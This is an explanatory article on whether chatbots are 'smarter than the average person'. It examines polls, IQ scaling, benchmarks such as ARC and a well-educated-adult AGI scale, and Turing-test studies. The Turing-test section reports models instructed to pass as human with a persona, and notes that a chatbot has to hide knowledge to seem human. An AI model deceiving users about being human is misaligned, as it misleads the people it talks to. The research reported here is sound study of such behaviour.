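# Is a chatbot smarter than the average person? What the claim means and how to test it

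## The claim, who makes it and the terms needed to examine it

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model, a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022, is the best known. Others include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Since ChatGPT's launch, journalists, company executives and many ordinary users have described these products as smarter than the average person or than most people. Their evidence is usually an IQ score, a result on a standard set of tasks or a conversation that impressed them.

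People who make the claim mean different things by "smarter", and they often compare the chatbot with someone other than the average person.

### How people state the claim

Headline writers often base the claim on an IQ score. *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, a 2024 news story in The Deep Dive about OpenAI's o1 model, adds in its headline that the chatbot is "Now Smarter than 9 out of 10 People". The score came from Maxim Lott, who runs TrackingAI.org, a website that publishes AI models' results on IQ tests. Lott gave o1 the Norwegian test of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly. Because the questions of a published test may have been in a model's training data, Lott also wrote new ones and kept them offline. o1 clearly outperformed other models on these too. This is decent evidence that o1 was better at such puzzles than its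 predecessors, but it doesn't test the headline's claim about people, because Lott compared o1's results on the new questions only with those of other models. The Deep Dive put the current IQ of AI somewhere between 100 and 120, and reported Lott's prediction that AIs would start to exceed 140 in 2026.

Company executives tend to speak of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which roughly means a machine with the breadth of human mental ability. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, citing among other results its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), a report on the news site Axios.

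Brockman was more guarded in what he told the reporters before that line. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, according to Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a passage from the technology site The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh, but readers who see the slogan without the qualifications will think that OpenAI announced much more than it did.

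OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, sets this definition beside Brockman's line. The definition concerns jobs, and people who do a job are usually better at it than the average person. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board. Most adults cannot do that at all, so a program that does it badly already beats the average person, but the charter's comparison is presumably with the engineers who do it for a living. A chatbot could therefore be far ahead of the average person on many tasks and still fall short of AGI by OpenAI's definition.

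### How many people believe it

Chatbot users often believe a more personal version of the claim, that the chatbot is smarter than they are. The figure journalists quote most comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. In January 2025 the center surveyed 500 US adults who had used a large language model. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) reports that 49% thought the models they used were smarter than they were, including 26% who chose "a lot smarter". *Close encounters of the AI kind*, which gives the question-by-question results, shows that another 18% thought the models about as smart as themselves, 20% thought them less smart, and 14% did not know. The margin of error was 5.1 percentage points.

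Some outlets reported this as a finding about all US adults. The Decoder's *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are* makes this error in its title, although its text correctly refers to users. FavTutor, a website for programming students, wrote that "half of the Americans" thought so. Only 52% of US adults were users at the time, and the Center asked nobody else the question. The share among all adults could therefore be anywhere from about 25% (49% of 52%), if no non-users believed that the models were smarter, to about 73%, if all of them did. This is why the Center attached an instruction to its results to attribute the answers to users, not to all adults.

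In a newer survey from the same center, *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026, including 1,163 users, and found that 56% of the users thought AI models were smarter than themselves. This is seven points higher than in the 2025 survey. The rise is somewhat larger than that survey's margin of error, so belief in the claim has probably grown, though by how much is uncertain. The figure again covers only users, and it can't be extrapolated to all adults with much confidence because estimates of how many people are users vary. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that only 49% ever used chatbots. Users also tend to be younger than non-users. In the Pew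 survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

Respondents in both Elon surveys compared the models with themselves. A July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens asked about the average person instead. In that poll, 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said it thinks worse and 25% said the two are about the same. With a margin of error of about four points, that is close to a tie. Opinion depended on the kind of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% put AI ahead of humans and 18% put it behind. The split was 33% to 28% for complex reasoning and 25% to 37% for creativity.

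Other answers in the YouGov poll are hard to reconcile. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by 4 points and ahead of the average college professor by 1, a surprisingly small difference. They put AI ahead of humans by 4 points, yet ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, mostly because each party's supporters had a low opinion of the other's. The answers seem to reflect how respondents feel about the people being compared with AI at least as much as any estimate of what AI can do. The polls are therefore good evidence that the claim is widespread, but very poor evidence that it is true, which has to be tested by giving chatbots and people the same tasks.

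### Language models, chatbots, benchmarks and baselines

Developers make a **large language model** by feeding a program text from books, websites and other sources. The program predicts what comes next at each point in the text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the program can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

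A **chatbot** is the product built around the model. It has a window to type in, standing instructions from the company and often extra tools, such as web search. ChatGPT is a chatbot, whereas GPT-6 Astra is a model. The difference matters when testing the claim because the same chatbot may run on a stronger model for paying customers, and the same model may do much better on a quiz with web search. A report that "ChatGPT scored 90%" is therefore incomplete without details of which model answered and what help it had. YouGov's respondents were judging "AI", and each could picture something different.

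A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. Lott used the Norwegian Mensa test as a benchmark, with 35 puzzles and one point for each correct answer. We can rank o1's score of 25 out of 35 (71%) against another model's score on the same test, but to compare it with people we need a **human baseline**, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Suppose that a random sample of adults averages 19 on the test and a class of mathematics students averages 29. A headline could then truthfully report that o1 scored above or below the human baseline, depending on which group it used.

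An average doesn't show how widely people in a group differ, so reports often give a **percentile** instead, which is the share of the group that scores below a given result. Someone at the 86th percentile has scored higher than 86% of the group. A percentile is different from the percentage of correct answers, though the two are easy to confuse. Getting 71% correct might be enough for the 95th percentile on a hard test but fall below the 20th on an easy one. A percentile also depends on the comparison group. The 86th percentile is much easier to reach among all adults than among applicants to a medical school. Neither result means "smarter than 86% of people" unless the test measures smartness and the group represents people in general.

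### How an IQ score works

An IQ is a percentile in another form. Before publishing an IQ test, its makers give it to a norm sample, a large group of people chosen to represent some population, usually the people of one country in a given age band. They work out the sample's average number of correct answers and its standard deviation, which is a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. They then rescale the results so that the average becomes 100 and one standard deviation becomes 15 points. In its simplest form the conversion is:

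IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average of the norm sample) ÷ standard deviation of the norm sample

Suppose the norm sample averages 19 correct answers out of 35, with a standard deviation of 5. A raw score of 25 is then 6 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the average, and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118. If the makers had recruited a stronger norm sample, with an average of 21 and the same spread, the same 25 correct answers would give an IQ of 112. The average IQ is 100 because the makers build the scale that way, and when a population gets better at a test, new norms bring its average back to 100.

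To get from an IQ back to a percentile, one assumes that scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which test makers generally arrange. An IQ of 116 is 16 points above the average, and 16 ÷ 15 is 1.07 standard deviations. In a normal distribution about 86% of cases lie below that point, so an IQ of 116 is at about the 86th percentile. An IQ of 136 is 36 ÷ 15 = 2.4 standard deviations above the average, with about 99% of cases below it. Other values work the same way:

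| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Percentile | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 1 in 2 |
| 110 | 0.67 | 75th | 1 in 4 |
| 116 | 1.07 | 86th | 1 in 7 |
| 120 | 1.33 | 91st | 1 in 11 |
| 130 | 2.00 | 98th | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.40 | 99th | 1 in 120 |
| 140 | 2.67 | 99.6th | 1 in 260 |

Converting IQ scores to percentiles is enough to catch some bad headlines. To be "smarter than 9 out of 10 people," o1 would need an IQ of about 119, the 90th percentile. The Deep Dive's own estimate for AI ranged from 100 to 120. The headline writer picked the flattering end of that range, where the claim is right if one accepts its other assumptions. At the bottom, o1 would only be as smart as the average person.

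An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population. It doesn't measure an amount of intelligence the way centimeters measure height, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. Going from 100 to 110 means overtaking a quarter of the population, while going from 130 to 140 means overtaking about 2% of it. Scores at the top of the scale are also based on very few people, since a norm sample of 1,000 would contain about four who scored above 140. A forecast that AI will gain 20 points in two years therefore predicts a change in rank, not how much more the later system will be able to do.

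Finally, the formula can convert any raw score into an IQ, including a chatbot's. Decades of research support using the result for people from the population that the norm sample represents. A chatbot's IQ is so far only the IQ that a person with the same number of correct answers would receive, and whether it means the same thing as a person's IQ is a separate question.

### The steps in judging the claim

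Somebody who has to judge such a claim, or run the comparison behind it, can take the work in this order.

1. Fix what "smarter" is to mean before looking at any scores. A rank on a puzzle test, the ability to do most paid work and a user's feeling of being outclassed are different standards, and a chatbot can meet one and fail another.
2. Look at the kind of evidence on offer and ask how much it could show at best. A conversation, a benchmark score and an IQ each go wrong in their own way.
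3. Try the same test on a search engine, a calculator or some other tool that nobody considers smart. If the tool does about as well as the chatbot, a high score on that test is no sign of intelligence.
4. Choose the people and the conditions. This means naming the group that stands for "the average person", and recording the model, its tools, the time allowed and how hard the people had reason to try.
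5. Set out the results for each ability separately, and only then consider whether they add up to a single verdict. A chatbot that knows more facts than nearly anyone and fails at puzzles most people find easy has no obvious place on one scale.
6. Write down the narrowest version of the claim that the evidence supports, with the model, the test, the date and the comparison group in the sentence.

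## Deciding what "smarter" is to mean

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. No result could therefore prove them wrong. The claim that a chatbot is "smarter than the average person" has the same problem until somebody defines "smarter".

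Psychologists don't agree on a definition of intelligence. When two dozen prominent ones defined it for a 1986 survey, each gave a somewhat different answer, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The tester therefore has to choose a definition, and the choice can decide the result. To see quickly what a definition implies, the tester can ask how a pocket calculator and an encyclopedia would do under it.

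### Knowing more and solving more

If "smarter" means knowing more, we can test the claim by giving the chatbot and a group of people the same quiz on a broad sample of facts. Someone who looked up the answers in an encyclopedia would beat nearly everyone, but few people would call the encyclopedia smart. People judge children similarly. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 survey of definitions, repeats the psychologist Robert Sternberg's observation that the children people call gifted are more often fast learners than "walking encyclopedias".

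If "smarter" means solving more problems of some kind, the evidence is a score on problems of that kind. By this definition, a calculator is smarter than the average person when the problems are long multiplications. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a machine and therefore reveal little about its intelligence.

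Chollet, who was a researcher at Google when he wrote the paper, uses chess to explain why we can learn something about people from the same tasks. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers can put the skill in directly. The inference from "good at this" to "smart" relies on how people become good at things, so it fails for a system that acquired the skill in a different way.

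These two definitions are still useful. Someone who needs a translator wants good translations, however the translator learned to produce them, and Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task is the goal. The problem is using a result based on either definition to support a broader claim.

### Learning new things from less experience

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. His definition takes into account the range of tasks (scope), what the system knew before it started (priors), how much practice or data it received (experience), and how far the test situations differ from those it practiced on (generalization difficulty). If two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, unless it began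 with much more relevant knowledge. Chollet objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data.

A calculator and an encyclopedia both score zero by this measure, since neither improves with practice. Evidence that a chatbot is smarter in this sense would have to come from unfamiliar tasks, with a count of how many examples or attempts the chatbot and the people each needed.

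Chollet designed a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A typical puzzle shows three to five pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best AI systems had exceeded 96% on the first version and reached 84.6% on the harder second version. It lists human performance as 100% on both, but on the second version that is what panels of people achieved together, while individuals averaged 60%. On public puzzles from the first version, the average online worker solved 77%. So the best systems had probably overtaken the average person at these puzzles, though the people and the systems didn't all work on the same ones.

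It is less clear whether those systems learned as efficiently as people. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners of a 2025 competition, who had limited computing power, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to score just 24% on the second version. Chollet had warned about skill acquired this way. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, also counts actions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels, according to the AGI Society. But the action count covers only experience gained during the test. A chatbot has already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and nobody has a good way to work out how much of it was relevant.

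*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, raises a more basic objection. It accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This doubt seems right, because a doctor who learned slowly but ended up making the best diagnoses in the hospital also has some claim to be called smart.

### Achieving goals in many environments

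Legg and Hutter boiled dozens of existing definitions down to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The terms are as follows.

- π is the agent, which can be a person, a chatbot or anything else that receives information and chooses actions.
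- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
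- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

A toy example with three environments shows that the formula can score a mediocre generalist above a perfect specialist. In this example, two simple games have complexities of 3 and 4 bits, and chess has 10 (in reality it would have far more). A specialist that plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each simple game and nothing at chess scores 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16), or about 0.094, which is 96 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that learns a little in many environments.

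Legg and Hutter need weights because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally in a finite total. They give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The accepted continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A tester who cares about performance in hospitals and offices has little reason to give most of the weight to the simplest games a computer can describe.

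A calculator or an encyclopedia would score close to the bottom, because it would collect only the rewards that some environments give regardless of what the agent does. No one knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that humans would not score very high compared with some learning programs, because human brains are specialized for human senses.

Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. In practice, the best available evidence is performance on a large and varied sample of unfamiliar tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the definition when they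 argue that high benchmark scores fall short of general intelligence. The definition supports their demand for breadth, but not their point that the underlying process matters, since the formula counts only results.

### Matching a well-educated adult

The definitions so far start from a theory of what intelligence is. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human test results instead. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test data. The list has ten areas, worth 10 points each:

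| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
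| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left abilities such as smell, touch and movement out of their areas because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes a broader list of human abilities that includes them.

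On this scale, a calculator gets less than 3 points out of 100. Arithmetic is worth 2, but part of that is for word problems, and quick calculation is worth 1. An encyclopedia, with a person to look up the answers, might get up to 8 for general knowledge. It would miss the 2 points for common sense, because few encyclopedias cover whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. It could arguably get another 4 for not inventing facts, a part of the retrieval score on which GPT-5 got 0. These are rough estimates, but they show that narrow tools score low because the test is broad.

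GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't show whether it was above or below the average person, because the scale has no human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing proposals generally lack one. The score also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was only 57% as smart as the average person. A score of 100 stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. An average adult would presumably score below 100, but nobody knows by how much.

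The result is also old. The framework's official page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, neither of which is still a leading model. Beyond those scores there is only a forecast. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in a note attached to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Anyone who wants to apply this definition to a current chatbot has to run the tests again.

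### Why many scores don't make one answer

Suppose a tester compares a chatbot with a representative group of adults on ten abilities, and it scores at the 99th percentile on eight and the 10th on the other two. Its average percentile is (8 × 99 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 81.2, which is well above the middle. But it fails a rule that requires at least the median on every ability. Further testing would not resolve the disagreement, because both rules use the same results.

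The weights also affect the average. If a job depends on the two weak abilities, the tester may want to give them more weight. The average drops below 50 once they carry just over 55% of the total weight.

Each rule can mislead. An average percentile of 81 doesn't mean that the chatbot beats 81% of people. If the ten abilities were unrelated in people, fewer than one person in 1,000 would average that high, whereas if they always went together, about one in five would. The median rule is much stricter than it sounds, because most people fall below the median on something. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, a moderately strong link, only about one person in 11 would reach the median on all ten. The average person fails this test too, so failing it is a poor reason to call a chatbot less smart than the average person. It is a better reason to say that the chatbot has a serious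 weakness, which is how Burnell and colleagues use a similar threshold with their own list of ten mental faculties.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that Hendrycks and colleagues' total score lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's score using averages that give more and more weight to weak areas. The ordinary average gave 58% (the published area scores add up to 57), the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. Fourati's preferred measure, which blends the whole range of averages, gave 24%.

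The objection has merit, since memory failures can spoil work that requires excellent reasoning. The exact numbers are less reliable. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should have made the result zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, but a replacement 1,000 times larger would have roughly doubled the 16% result.

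Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the point. They write that other weights could be reasonable and that a system scoring 90% overall might still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, treats the well-educated-adult standard as requiring a system to match such an adult across the full profile. On that reading, the total hardly matters.

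The choice of weights matters less when comparing people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An uneven profile, such as the 99th percentile on eight abilities and the 10th on two, is rare in people but normal for chatbots.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Smarter" can be a claim about one task, about most of the tasks somebody tested, or about ability overall. Take the sentence "ChatGPT is smarter than the average person." Here is a testable version at each strength:

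1. **On this task.** GPT-6 Astra, used in ChatGPT without web search, answers more of 200 newly written general-knowledge questions correctly than the median of 500 randomly chosen US adults working without reference books.
2. **On most tasks tested.** Under the same conditions, it beats the median of those adults on at least 14 of 20 tests that the testers listed before running any of them.
3. **Overall.** It has a higher weighted average than the median adult in that group across ten broad abilities, with the abilities, tests and weights all published in advance.

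The 200 questions can settle the claim about general knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence for or against the other two claims. The result for the 20-test claim depends on which tests are chosen. Replacing five reasoning tests with five vocabulary tests could turn a narrow loss into a comfortable win, so the result applies only to those 20 tests and should be reported with their names. To defend the overall claim, a tester must also argue that the ten abilities cover what people mean by "smart" and that the weights are reasonable. A critic who prefers the median-on-everything rule can accept every score and still reject the conclusion.

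Headlines often make claims about overall ability from evidence about one task, as the one about o1's puzzle score did. But a system can easily outperform people on one task without being smarter overall. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the systems of 2025 to be far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks but narrower overall.

Even the claim about one task needs a scoring rule. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Which figure is fair depends on whether a user needs one good answer or the same good answer every time. People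 should be scored by the same rule as the models, since they also make mistakes on easy questions when they see enough of them.

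## What a good conversation shows

Many people who call a chatbot smart have talked with one but have seen no test scores. In Rainie and Anderson's 2026 survey, more than half of users considered the models smarter than themselves, and most presumably got that impression from their own conversations.

Judging people's intelligence by their conversation is reasonable because human mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a mortgage clearly can probably also read a contract and plan a budget. *AI and its consequences for the written word* connects this way of judging with a saying of the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, that what is dimly said is dimly thought. People impressed by chatbots reverse the saying and assume that what is clearly said is clearly thought. The article points out that this inference is not logically valid, though its conclusion may still be true. It also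 suggests that talk impresses people more than other feats of computing because a chatbot makes them feel that someone is on the other side, which a computer printing thousands of correct decimals rarely does.

We link good speech to other abilities because of our experience with people. But developers train a language model directly to produce text, so we should expect it to write fluently, whatever else it can do. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and zero for retaining what it had recently learned. A person with those two scores would have severe amnesia, but a stranger might not notice it in a short chat.

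### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing turned conversation into a formal test. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most researchers now use the term "Turing test" for a version in which the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person.

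Typing hides the players' voices and looks but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. The imagined player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but a slow, wrong answer helps a machine pass as human, because adding instantly would give it away. He did note that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a person pretending to be a machine.

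Turing predicted that in about 50 years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. A machine would fulfill this prediction by fooling three interrogators in ten, but Turing did not set that figure as a pass mark.

The game was also meant to answer a different question from the one about the average person. The philosopher Ned Block writes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that "intelligent" in discussions of the Turing test means something like having thought or reason, not what we mean when we call one person more intelligent than another.

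### GPT-4.5 against real people

In earlier tests with one person and one machine, interrogators detected older language models more than 90% of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a very different result for newer models.

Each game had an interrogator, a human witness and an AI witness. The interrogator questioned both witnesses in side-by-side chats for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters. The interrogator then chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. Half of the games lasted no more than eight messages.

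The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player was scheduled for eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, so the interrogators and human witnesses came from the same group. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games.

Jones and Bergen tested the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. They also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that picks its replies by looking for key words. For example, if someone types a sentence containing "father", ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak program.

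Jones and Bergen told all three models that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The instructions also included details of the game and some recent news. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

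The win rate below is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human. If interrogators couldn't tell a system from a person, its win rate would be about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
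| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human more often than the real people in both groups, by far more than luck would explain. LLaMa was judged human more often than the Prolific workers and about as often as the students. ELIZA did poorly, so the interrogators probably weren't just guessing.

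Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific workers, each lasting a fixed 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. Tripling the time helped people identify ELIZA, but they still couldn't pick out the language models.

A smaller study suggests that the result isn't limited to English or to a researcher-written persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. They set no time limit and had the model write its own role instructions from the description that the human players received. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few verdicts,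 the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a human, but the judges clearly couldn't do so easily.

### Why passing is not a measure of intelligence

These experiments support the claim that several language models, given suitable instructions, can pass for a person in a short text chat with a stranger who has no special training. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI experts, or people with money at stake, might be better judges. Some researchers go further and count the result as evidence that current models have general intelligence.

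The win rates make no sense as a ranking of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it, although the model was the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which Block describes as about two hundred lines of code. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Interrogators rarely looked for intelligence in the usual sense. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, but made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on slang, typos and grammar were wrong much more often than right, because the model had written like someone chatting with a friend.

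A clever answer can even make a witness seem like a machine. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. A chatbot that can name the capital of every country therefore has to hide that knowledge to pass as human. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by displaying knowledge.

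The win rate also can't show that a chatbot is "smarter than the average person". Two people playing against each other as witnesses would average a 50% win rate, whether their IQs were 90 or 140. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means it fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

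Passing the test takes more than simple tricks. To reach 50%, a model has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with, and slang alone won't achieve that. It must also follow the conversation and give replies that fit. These are real abilities, and programs lacked them for decades. But nearly every adult has them too, so they don't make a chatbot smarter than the average person.

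### A machine with stored replies

Block's main objection to the Turing test is more radical. Even a machine that gave sensible answers to every possible question might have no intelligence at all. Block describes how such a machine could work:

1. Take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, since there are only so many words and so much time.
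2. Have a team of programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Store these conversations in the machine.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
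5. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine would pass an hour-long test just by looking up its replies. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. We therefore need to know something about how a system produces its behavior to judge whether that behavior is intelligent.

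In Block's other example, a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He is sure to win one game or draw both, even with no skill at chess.

The machine is impractical to build. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that this doesn't matter, because the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence simply *meant* the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and it isn't one.

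In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information a memorizing machine could store and transmit under the laws of physics. He concluded in his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

Both can be right, because Block is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means and Shieber about what we can infer from a good conversation in the actual universe. Shieber's point matters more for judging a real chatbot. A large model is trained on trillions of words, a number with 13 or 14 digits, whereas the number of conversations in Block's example has about 1,500 digits. A chatbot that stays sensible through a long and unusual conversation can't be looking up the whole exchange.

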